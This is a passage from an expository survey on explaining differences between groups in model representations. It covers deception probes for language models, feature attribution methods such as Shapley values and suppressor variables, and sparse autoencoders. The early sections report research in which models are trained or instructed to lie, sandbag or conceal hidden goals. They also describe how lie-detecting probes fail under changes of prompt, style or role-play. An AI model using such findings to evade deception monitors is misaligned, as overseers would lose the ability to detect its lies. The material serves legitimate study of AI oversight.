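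*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then somebody who claims to be an ally or a rival asks the language model for it. The model should give an ally the correct bit and a rival the opposite one.

| Who asks | Secret bit | True answer | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
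| Rival | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on conversations with allies could be a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are opposites, so whenever the probe ranks a pair of trials correctly under one label, it ranks them incorrectly under the other. The two AUCs therefore add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with rewards for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on ally conversations had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth on rival conversations, which means its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. The activations therefore still contained information about the truth, and a probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on them.

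The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second probe had about twice as many training examples, including rival conversations with the truth labelled. That probe may also have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model was this time instructed to deceive and had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe was at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which is hard to explain by copying alone.

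Aliasing does not determine which property a probe will follow. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-trained probes predicted the truth with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Even small changes in the training prompts can affect which property a probe follows. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals. A probe trained under one variant and a probe trained under a reference instruction both had perfect accuracy on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations their AUCs were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

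### Partial aliasing in lie detectors

The labels need not match perfectly to cause trouble. In a common design for deception probes, the model is given the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell which instruction came first. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often this label agrees with whether the model actually lied:

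agreement = ½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

where d₁ and d₂ are the rates of lying under the honest and deceptive instructions, and both instructions are equally common. If d₁ is 0 and d₂ is 1, the labels are perfectly aliased.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, instructed four sizes of Gemma 3 to lie, but between 29% and 41% of the resulting answers were correct. If the models never lied when instructed to be honest, the labels "instructed to lie" and "answered falsely" agreed on about 80 to 86% of the examples. A probe that detected lies should have treated the failed lies like honest answers. Instead, the probe for the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.998 for successful lies and 0.999 for failed ones. It was detecting the instruction, or perhaps an intention to follow it, rather than whether the answer was false.

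A probe can make this kind of error and still succeed on new topics. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography, and it had an AUC of 1.000 on lies about science and history. But, as Nyoma acknowledges, every lie came in response to the same role-play template and every honest answer in response to a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the template would have transferred just as well.

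### The role-play stress test

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on three models playing characters, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, who reject established facts. The models produced 8,916 responses, half as an ordinary assistant and half in character. Any response that contradicted what the model says as an assistant counted as a lie, even if the character would believe it.

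At first, each response followed the system prompt that had produced it. Most of the probes did well, but the prompt alone was enough to identify the lies. The researchers then placed both the true and the false responses, with their wording unchanged, after the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer distinguished the lies from the true responses.

They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with a property that usually accompanies it. In the likelihood test, earlier examples make a false answer more probable than a true one. In the belief test, the model plays somebody who privately believes a falsehood. In the compliance test, the false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true one breaks it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answers "[11]" or "(13)".

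These are the AUCs for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, along with a new one that von Klinski and colleagues designed:

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
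| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a shared prompt, two of these probes fell below chance, so they tended to rank true responses as more deceptive than lies. In the compliance test, every published probe was below chance except one whose scores were reversed in other tests. This suggests that many of the probes had partly learned to detect disobedience. In most training data, a model that lies is also disobeying the rule to be honest.

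### Changes of style

Kumar tested a different cue, the style of the answers. Probes trained on honest and deceptive answers in plain prose had AUCs of at least 0.998. When Kumar told the models to answer in one of eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and a robot, the average AUC fell to 0.65 for the smallest model, 0.76 and 0.61 for the next two, and 0.49 for the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. Kumar suggests that larger models adopt a style more thoroughly and so overwrite the cues the probes had learned.

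Adding four of the styles to the training data produced an average AUC of 0.983 on the other four for the largest model. The earlier average for the same four styles was 0.485, but Kumar had also switched from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe trained only on plain prose already had an AUC of 0.921. The varied training data therefore account for the improvement from 0.921 to 0.983, and Kumar attributes the rest to the change of layer. That makes it doubtful that narrow training data were the main cause of the collapse, as Kumar concludes.

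### Surface cues, or several kinds of deception?

These failures may mean that the probes learned cues that happened to accompany deception in their training data, such as an instruction, a template or a style. They may instead mean that "deception" covers several things that a model represents differently, so a probe for one kind of lie would not necessarily detect another.

The shared-prompt test favours the first interpretation. Moving the same responses to a different prompt lowered one probe's AUC from 0.90 to 0.33, even though it introduced no new kind of lie. The failed lies in Kumar's study also suggest that the probe responds to a cue, since it gave high scores to answers that were not lies.

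Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for the second in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts in the training data. They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The standard instructions gave an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best type for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The biggest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, was on questions that a model can answer correctly but is under pressure to lie about.

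The figure of 0.797 is optimistic because they chose the winning probes after seeing the results, and the best of many probes will look good partly by luck. But luck doesn't fully explain the results. When they chose a probe using half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, against 6% by chance. In a separate test with artificial examples of each type, the matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, where chance would give about three. However, the importance of the instructions fits the first interpretation equally well, since different instructions also supply different surface cues.

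Tests of transfer between datasets have the same ambiguity. In the largest model, Kumar's probe for instructed lies had an AUC of 1.00 on its own dataset but 0.15 on lies told under pressure. The datasets differ in both the kind of lie and the prompts, so either could explain the drop. Kumar also rejects a single deception direction, because a probe restricted to the direction in which the activations vary most has an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.80. That result shows only that deception is not the largest source of variation. A single direction does separate the classes on that dataset, since Kumar's linear probes, which each score items along one direction, w, reach an AUC of 0.998 or more there.

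Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, find some truth in both interpretations. They trained probes on five types of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four types, but the AUC was only about 0.55 on two other datasets. One contains *sycophantic* lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. In the other, the model plays a dishonest person and a true statement counts as the lie. A probe trained on this second dataset had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, partly because of the reversed labels.

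The angle between two probes' weights was a poor guide to whether they would transfer. Ying and colleagues had more success with a version that takes account of how the test data vary:

(wA · Σ wB) / √((wA · Σ wA)(wB · Σ wB))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test embeddings. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test items. This correlation accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. Two probes can have very different weights but give similar scores if the weights differ mainly in directions along which the embeddings barely vary.

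A single linear probe trained on all the datasets worked on each of them. This doesn't prove that the model has one general representation of truth. If one kind of lie shifts the embedding along a direction u and another shifts it along a perpendicular direction v, a probe with weights u + v detects both. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility. After removing the shared directions from the embeddings, they also found others that predicted truth well on one dataset but were close to chance on the rest. These directions are the best evidence that some of what a probe detects is specific to one kind of lie.

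Better evidence for a shared signal comes from probes that work on kinds of deception absent from their training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios. It reached AUCs of 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance). They then restricted the probe to about 15 of the 100 main directions of variation in the role-play data, still learning the weights from role-play alone, and the AUCs rose to about 0.93 and 0.83. The datasets therefore shared a signal that the original probe had missed. But the researchers needed labelled examples of the new deception to choose the directions. When a language model chose them instead, using descriptions of what each direction seemed to represent, the AUCs were 0.881 and 0.662.

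### What decorrelated training data can repair

If a cue always accompanies lies in the training data, the remedy is to add examples in which it does not. Von Klinski and colleagues did this for their new probe. They added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer to a set of true and false statements, so that the false answer was both the obedient and the more probable one. As expected, the probe then passed the compliance and likelihood tests. Its AUC of 0.98 with shared character prompts is more informative, because the training data contained no such characters. The AUC for the character responses stayed at 0.90 or above on all three models.

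In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea on a larger scale, with 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. They balanced honest and deceptive examples and controlled for length and the number of messages. In many of the conversations, the model gives an honest or a deceptive answer, and the user then asks whether it was accurate. "Yes" is honest after an honest answer and a lie after a deceptive one, while "no" is the reverse. A probe has to combine the reply with the honesty of the earlier answer, because neither alone reveals the label.

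The probes' training data consisted mainly of lies that contradict something earlier in the conversation, but the probes also detected lies that nobody could identify from the text. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. The best probe told the denials apart with an AUC of 0.995. In another test, a probe distinguished a model's real hidden goal from other goals with an AUC of up to 0.997, so it was not just recognising which model was speaking. These results suggest that different kinds of lie share a signal, although a probe trained on 28 sources could also have learned many separate cues. The best probe was a small neural network that combined information from several layers and many words, so its success does not show that the signal lies along one direction.

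Decorrelation requires labelled examples of the behaviour, which are hard to get for a model that nobody has yet caught lying. It also works only for known cues. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe had an almost perfect AUC in the likelihood, belief and compliance tests, but an AUC of 0.171 with shared character prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore think other confounding cues probably remain to be found.

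## Feature attribution: assigning the separation to inputs

Unlike a probe, which can test only for a labelled property, feature attribution needs no labels beyond group membership. It starts with a classifier that already tells the two groups apart and gives each input a share of the credit for the classifier's score. The inputs might be the pixels of a retinal photograph, the 42 measurements in Yamashita and colleagues' regression, or the coordinates of an embedding.

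Let f(x) be the classifier's score for an item x with inputs x1, x2, …, xd. An attribution is a list of d numbers, one for each input. Different methods can give the same input numbers with opposite signs, so we need to know what each number measures.

### Gradients

The gradient score for input j is ∂f/∂xj, the rate at which f changes when xj alone changes slightly. For a linear classifier, this score is the weight wj. For an image, the pixels' scores form a heat map called a saliency map, like those from the X-ray study in the section on confounding. One can also calculate gradients for features inside a network, as with the SAE features in the section on interventions.

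A gradient describes only the item's immediate surroundings. *Integrated gradients* follows a straight line from a baseline item x′, such as a black image, to x. It averages the gradient along the line and multiplies the average by the change in the input:

ej = (xj − x′j) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xj at x′ + t(x − x′)] dt

Suppose f = x1 + x1x2, the item is (2, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0), so the score rises from 0 to 8. At the item, the gradient is 4 for x1 and 2 for x2. Along the straight line from the baseline to the item, the average gradient is 2.5 for x1 and 1 for x2, so their shares are 2 × 2.5 = 5 and 3 × 1 = 3. Unlike the gradients at the item, these shares add up to the change in the score.

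### Shapley values

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Let v(S) be the score the classifier would give if it knew only the inputs in the set S. The Shapley value of input j is

φj = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with j added) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. If we add the inputs in random order, the fraction is the chance that exactly those in S come before j. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score when we add j.

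Two inputs can be added in only two orders. In the example above, let any missing input take its baseline value of 0. The score is then 0 with no inputs, 2 with x1 alone, 0 with x2 alone and 8 with both. Adding x1 raises the score by 2 if it is added first and by 8 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5. Adding x2 raises the score by 0 if it is added first and by 6 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 3. These values match those from integrated gradients here, but the two methods don't always agree.

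One can average the model's output over values of the missing inputs that occur in the data, instead of using a fixed baseline. The *interventional* version draws these values from their overall distribution, regardless of the known inputs. The *observational* version draws them from items that have the same known inputs. Suppose f = x1, and x1 and x2 follow standard normal distributions with a correlation of 0.8. For an item with both inputs equal to 1, the interventional shares are 1 and 0. The observational shares are 0.6 and 0.4, because x1 averages 0.8 among items with x2 = 1.

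The observational version gives credit to an input that the classifier ignores. In the hospital example in the first section, it would give some credit to the thickened lung lining, although the model uses only the printed letter. Chen and colleagues call the interventional version "true to the model" and the observational version "true to the data", and argue that neither is right in general. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends the interventional version for models that use few inputs and the observational one when the inputs are highly correlated. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice as still controversial.

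### From one item to a whole group

These shares explain the score of a single item. To explain a difference between groups, one has to combine the shares of many items, and the result depends on how one combines them.

For a linear classifier, the interventional Shapley value of input j is wj times xj minus its average, that is, wj(xj − average of xj). If we average these values within each group and subtract one group's average from the other's, we get wj times the difference between the groups' means of xj. These differences sum over all inputs to the gap between the groups' average scores, so they divide the separation among the inputs.

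Researchers often average the absolute values instead. That average measures how strongly an input moves the scores in either direction, so it can be large even if the input moves them just as much in both groups. A signed average, by contrast, may make an input appear to have no effect if it raises half of a group's scores and lowers the other half.

In *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues (2020) found another problem when there are more than two groups. They averaged integrated gradients over all pairs of items from two groups, using one group's items as baselines for the other's. The averages were inconsistent because each comparison explained the score for a different target group. The average for groups A and C did not equal the average for A and B plus the average for B and C.

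### Moving one group onto another

Plumb and colleagues therefore developed a method specifically for groups, which they call Transitive Global Translations. Let r be the network that turns an item into its embedding. The method looks for a list of changes, δ, that one can add to the inputs of every item in group A so that their embeddings land among those of group B. It minimises

‖r(x̄A + δ) − r̄B‖² + λ Σ |δj|

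where x̄A is the average item in group A and r̄B is the average embedding in group B. The squared distance is small if the changes take the average item to the right place. The penalty, whose strength is λ, pushes most of the changes to zero. Without it there would usually be many solutions, because an embedding has fewer numbers than the item it represents.

To keep the explanations consistent, the method stores one list of changes, δi, for each group i, measured from a reference group. The change from group i to group j is then δj − δi. The change from A to B is therefore the negative of the change from B to A, and the changes from A to B and from B to C add up to the change from A to C.

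Plumb and colleagues evaluate an explanation by its *correctness*, the share of moved items that land close to a member of the target group, and its *coverage*, the share of the target group that has a moved item close to it. If the target group is more spread out than the starting group, correctness can be high but coverage will be low, because adding the same numbers to every item can't spread them out.

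In an artificial test, two variables determined four groups, a third was noise and a fourth was a near-copy of the first. For one pair of groups, the differences between the means were −1.02, 0.04, 0.01 and −1.03. The method's changes were −1.09, 0.01, 0.03 and 0, so it left out the copy and explained the representation equally well. The penalty favours dropping one of two near-duplicates, but it does not establish which caused the other, and the data would have looked almost the same if the copy had been the cause. Plumb and colleagues' claim that the method identified the causal structure is therefore too strong.

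The single-cell data record the activity of many genes in individual retinal neurons. A neural network placed the cells in two dimensions, where they formed groups that earlier work had matched to cell types. The difference in means between two of these groups involved many hundreds of genes. When Plumb and colleagues moved cells from one group using only the 250 largest differences, most missed the target group. The new method also used 250 genes, still a long list to interpret, but its moved cells landed in the target group and covered it much better. It also did better on average over all pairs of groups, and its advantage grew as the number of genes fell.

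The method needed to change far fewer inputs on three smaller datasets. Petal width alone was nearly enough to distinguish groups of irises, but the method needed about three inputs for heart patients and five for Boston houses. In the heart data, the main difference between a moderate-risk and a high-risk group was that the first consisted of men and the second of women. Plumb and colleagues consider this plausible because heart disease is the leading cause of death in women, but that doesn't show that women are at higher risk than men.

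In a better test, the researchers created known differences by copying one group in each dataset, shifting one or two of the copy's inputs and adding the copy to the data. The method identified which inputs had been shifted and by roughly how much, even after the researchers retrained the network on the enlarged dataset. The explanations for the original groups stayed much the same.

### An input that helps but does not differ

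An input can be important to a classifier even if it has the same distribution in both groups. Suppose that z is +1 in one group and −1 in the other. One instrument measures z together with normally distributed noise n, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Another picks up only the noise:

x1 = z + n
x2 = n

The best classifier that uses x1 alone puts the cut-off at 0. It makes a mistake whenever the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, so its accuracy is Φ(1/2), or 69%. A classifier that uses x2 alone does no better than chance. But x1 − x2 = z, so a classifier that subtracts x2 from x1 is 100% accurate. Its weights are (1, −1), which are equal in magnitude.

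Statisticians call x2 a *suppressor variable*. It has no association with the group label, but it improves prediction because it cancels the noise in x1. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of two sensors on the head, one that records brain activity mixed with the heartbeat and one that records only the heartbeat. In another of the paper's examples, the best classifier gives the uninformative input twice the weight of the informative one.

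They distinguish between a classifier's weights, or *filter*, and its *pattern*. The filter combines the inputs to extract a signal, while the pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each input. For a linear classifier with score s, the pattern is

a = Σx w / Var(s)

where Σx is the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the example, x1 has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, x2 has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying the matrix by the weights gives

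5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1
4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

The score has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). This is correct because the groups differ in x1 but not in x2.

The same calculation explains why a probe's weights do not describe how two groups differ. The pattern of a linear probe fitted by least squares is proportional to the difference between the groups' average embeddings, so it misses any difference that leaves the averages unchanged. For example, if each item is a pair of coin tosses that match in one group but not in the other, the pattern is zero for both tosses, although together they identify the group perfectly.

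### Which methods credit suppressors

Consider a member of the first group with n = 2, so that x1 = 3, x2 = 2 and the score x1 − x2 is 1. The methods give the following results:

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, from a baseline of (0, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley value, interventional | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley value, observational | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Smallest change that reaches the cut-off | −0.5 | +0.5 |
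| Accuracy lost by shuffling the input, percentage points | 50 | 36 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Only the pattern assigns zero to x2, and the two Shapley versions give x2 shares of opposite sign. The last two rows describe the classifier as a whole, while the integrated gradients, Shapley values and smallest change are specific to this item.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result for the best possible classifier, allowing any correlation between the noise in the two inputs. Whenever this correlation is not zero, all the methods in the table except the pattern give credit to the suppressor. So does LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each item. The methods that give it no credit include the pattern; FIRM, which measures how much the classifier's average score varies with an input;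 and one version of Shapley values based on explained variance. These methods all account for how the inputs are correlated in the data. The observational Shapley value does too but still gives the suppressor credit, so accounting for the correlation is not enough by itself.

The result also depends on how we average over each group. In the example, x2's interventional Shapley value averages 0 in both groups, so the difference between the groups' signed averages is attributed entirely to x1. The average absolute values, however, are 1.79 for x1 and 1.60 for x2. If we explain the predicted label, +1 or −1, instead of the score, x2's signed average in the first group is 0.36 out of 1. Signed averages therefore guard against suppressors for linear scores but not for classifiers in general.

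*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested many of the methods on 100 artificial datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal that distinguished the two classes appeared in the upper and lower left corners of the images. A distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right corners. A good heat map should highlight the two left corners but not the upper right.

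They scored each heat map by its AUC for telling signal pixels from the others. Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, LIME and two methods based on shuffling inputs had AUCs of only about 0.6. Shapley values did moderately well, and patterns and FIRM were close to perfect. Some methods assigned more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, than to the lower left corner, which contained only the signal.

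The problem may be less severe in real data. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) took recordings from 38 electrodes in a patient's brain and added an artificial signal to the data from some of the electrodes. Electrodes without the signal rarely ranked among the ten with the largest weights, except when the signal was weak. The weights can therefore be a reasonable guide to the difference in some datasets, but Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda acknowledge that it is hard to know whether a given dataset is one of them.

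### Does the model use the suppressor?

One can reply that attribution is supposed to explain the model, and the model does use x2. If we change x2 from 2 to 4 and leave x1 at 3, the score falls from 1 to −1, so the classifier assigns the item to the other group. By the definition in the first section, x2 is a cause in the model. Removing x2 because it has no association with the label would reduce accuracy from 100% to 69%.

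This reply is correct, but people often want to know more. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that it isn't clear what "using a feature" means in such cases. Editing x2 alone changes the score. But if the noise increases by 1, both inputs increase by 1 and the score stays the same, because the classifier uses x2 to cancel the noise.

The difference matters when the input is a sensitive attribute, such as sex. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs by sex. A good classifier will subtract the normal level for the patient's sex. An attribution method will then assign importance to sex, and a doctor may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk. Similarly, a large weight on sex in a hiring model could reflect discrimination, or it could remove an irrelevant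 difference between the sexes from another input.

Haufe and colleagues argue that researchers should define a correct explanation before designing a method to produce one. For many purposes, they propose a minimum requirement called the *statistical association property*, under which a method may credit an input only if that input is associated with the target. Researchers can check whether a method has this property by proof or with artificial data for which they know the right answer. A common alternative test is to remove the inputs with the most credit and see whether accuracy falls. But removing a suppressor also lowers accuracy, so a method that highlights suppressors would do well on this test.

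They also acknowledge that no single definition suits every purpose. A developer who wants to discard unused inputs needs a list that includes suppressors, while a scientist looking for differences between groups needs one that excludes them. The association property therefore works for the scientist but would give the developer the wrong list. Even for the scientist it is only a minimum requirement, because the letter on the hospital's X-rays is associated with disease and would satisfy it.

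### Why the choice needs causal knowledge

One could satisfy the association property by examining inputs one at a time, but would then miss combinations such as the matching coin tosses. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, try to keep such combinations without crediting suppressors. Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The patient's blood glucose is

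G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes, regardless of what they eat.

Suppose a glucose test result is 130. The probability of diabetes is about 99% if carbohydrate intake C was 20, 21% if it was 60 and less than 0.1% if it was 100, because a large breakfast would explain the high glucose. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give high carbohydrate intake a negative attribution, which could be misread as evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

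This is *collider bias*. A collider is a variable with two causes. Here the collider is glucose, which depends on both breakfast and diabetes. The two causes are independent overall but become associated among people with the same glucose level. In the earlier example, x1 is a collider because it depends on both z and x2.

Ordinary Shapley values measure how much an input adds when one has *observed* the others. Martin and Haufe instead measure how much it adds when one has *set* the others by intervention. For an input Xj and a set S of other inputs, the contribution is

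E[Y | Xj, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where do(S) means fixing the inputs in S from outside, which disconnects them from their usual causes. The cc-Shapley value averages these contributions with the usual Shapley weights. If somebody set a patient's glucose to 130 artificially, it would tell us nothing about diabetes, and neither would the patient's breakfast. Breakfast therefore gets a share of 0. Glucose keeps its credit, including the extra credit it deserves when we know what the patient ate.

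For the item in the table, the cc-Shapley values are 0.82 for x1 and 0 for x2. They don't add up to the score of 1, because x2 no longer receives the 0.18 that the observational version gave it. Because cc-Shapley treats the input under study differently from the others, its values do not divide a separation into parts that add up to the whole.

Some Shapley methods that use interventions still credit suppressors. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes one that explains the model's output rather than the target. For the same item, it gives 2 to x1 and −1 to x2. Martin and Haufe found that this method gave breakfast a negative share, which may describe the model correctly even though it misdescribes diabetes.

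The data alone can't always show which reading is correct. Martin and Haufe simulated patients for whom a high body-mass index (BMI) raised the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raised blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values for high BMI were negative, because among people with similar blood sugar, those with a high BMI were less likely to have diabetes. The cc-Shapley value was positive. If blood sugar instead caused both BMI and diabetes, comparing people with similar blood sugar would be the right way to remove its influence, and a negative value would mean that a high BMI really was protective. Both causal diagrams connect all three variables and can produce exactly the same data, so one needs outside knowledge to tell which is true.

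Martin and Haufe also applied their method to measurements of eight proteins, predicting the level of one from the others and using a causal diagram from earlier research. On its own, the protein PKC had a slight positive association with the target, but its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative. Its cc-Shapley values remained slightly positive, as expected if collider bias had made the ordinary values differ from the association. However, this evidence is only as convincing as the diagram, because there was no independent measure of each protein's correct share.

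In another test, an algorithm inferred the causal diagrams of 3,000 randomly generated linear systems from their data. The method removed the distortion when a second input acted mainly as a collider. The inference relied on the systems being linear with non-normal noise, conditions that real data may not meet.

The method also assumes that no hidden factor influences several of the variables. For each input, it requires two fitted models for every set of the other inputs, and the number of sets doubles with each additional input. With 20 inputs, there are more than 500,000 sets for each input. Each input must also mean the same thing for every item. A blood test meets this condition, but a pixel may show a vessel in one photograph and the optic disc in another.

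## Sparse autoencoders: describing the difference in learned features

Feature attribution explains little when the inputs are the coordinates of an embedding, which usually mean nothing by themselves. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) represents the embedding with a dictionary of learned features, only a few of which are active for any one item. Many of these features correspond to recognisable properties, such as mentions of dogs. We can therefore compare two groups property by property without having to list the properties in advance, as we would for probing.

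### How an SAE works

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Its first part, the *encoder*, turns an embedding h into a list z of M activation strengths, one for each feature in the dictionary:

z = ReLU(W(h − c) + b)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second part, the *decoder*, multiplies each feature's direction dj by its activation strength and adds up the results:

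ĥ = c + z1d1 + z2d2 + … + zMdM

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z1 + z2 + … + zM)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction ĥ. The second penalises the activations and pushes most of them to zero, more strongly when λ is larger. The directions have a length of 1 because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. Many SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest activations (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*).

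Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare the dictionary to a vocabulary to explain why sparsity can produce recognisable features. Somebody who sees a tree by a pavement every day might invent one word for the combination. To describe a tree in a field, they would then need that word plus another meaning "without the pavement". If the scenes are varied enough, separate words for "tree" and "pavement" give shorter descriptions on average. The paper proves a version of this, assuming that embeddings are sums of a few directions. But if trees and pavements always occur together in the training data, no SAE can separate them, just as no probe can separate two aliased labels.

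The features that training produces are numbered but unlabeled. To label a feature, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* gives a language model ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that do not, and asks what the first ten have in common. The answer, such as "mentions of dogs", becomes the label.

### Dividing up the gap between the means

Let r be the *residual*, the part of an embedding that the SAE fails to reproduce. Then h = ĥ + r exactly. If we average this equation over each group and subtract one average from the other, the constant c cancels:

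μA − μB = Δ1d1 + Δ2d2 + … + ΔMdM + Δr

Here Δj is the difference between the groups' average activations of feature j, and Δr is the difference between their average residuals. The difference between the groups' average embeddings is therefore a sum over features plus the remainder Δr.

Suppose there are two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose average activations are higher in group A by 2 and 1. If the average residuals are equal, the gap is

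2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

The gap g has squared length 2.6² + 0.8² = 7.4, and feature j's share of it is Δj(dj · g)/‖g‖². The first feature contributes 2 × 2.6 = 5.2, or 70%, and the second contributes 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2, or 30%. The mean-difference probe uses g as its weights, so these are also the features' shares of the difference between the groups' average scores on that probe.

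Separately, the two features would produce gaps with squared lengths of 4 and 1, which add up to 5. The other 2.4 comes from the overlap between their directions, and the formula gives half of it to each feature. Shares can also be negative. If the second feature were less active in group A by 1, the gap would be (1.4, −0.8), and the shares would be 108% and −8%.

Now suppose the actual gap is (2.6, 1.8), so the SAE misses a difference of (0, 1). The two features then account for 52% and 30%, and the residual for 18%. A large residual share suggests that the dictionary lacks something that distinguishes the groups.

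Like the distance between the means, this calculation misses any difference that leaves the averages unchanged. It also requires feature activations from the same embeddings that were averaged. For long texts, researchers often take each feature's highest activation over all the words, and those maxima do not add up to the difference between the mean embeddings.

### Comparing the groups feature by feature

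A typical comparison has five steps:

1. Run the items in both groups through the same model and the same SAE.
2. Compare each feature's frequency, average strength or whole distribution of strengths between the groups.
3. Test the differences, allowing for the number of features, and keep the ones that pass.
4. Label the remaining features.
5. On held-out items, have a person or a language model judge whether each item has the property in the label, without knowing which group it came from, and compare the frequencies.

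The last step is important because people will read the label as the explanation, and the label may not match the feature.

Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *LatentDiff*, compare sets of images in this way, using embeddings from pretrained vision models such as CLIP. They divide each feature's activation strengths into ranges and calculate the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*:

JSD = ½ Σ a ln(a/m) + ½ Σ b ln(b/m)

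Here a and b are the proportions of the two groups that fall in a given range, m is the average of a and b, and the sums run over the ranges. The features with the highest divergence come first, and the sign of the difference in average activation shows in which group each feature is more active.

The choice of measure affects which differences rank highest. A binary feature that is on in 5% of one group and none of the other has a divergence of 0.018, while one that is on in 50% of one group and 40% of the other has a divergence of only 0.005. Ranking by the difference in frequency would reverse the order. The divergence is therefore better for finding rare features that one group lacks altogether.

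Flora and colleagues tested their method on differences of this kind. In one example, both sets contain photographs of dogs in many settings, but dogs with surfboards appear only in the first set and dogs with motorcycles only in the second. The distinctive photographs make up about 5% of a typical set. A method must name the planted objects, and it is scored by the cosine similarity between the text embeddings of its description and the right answer. The comparison method, VisDiff, captions the images and has a language model propose differences.

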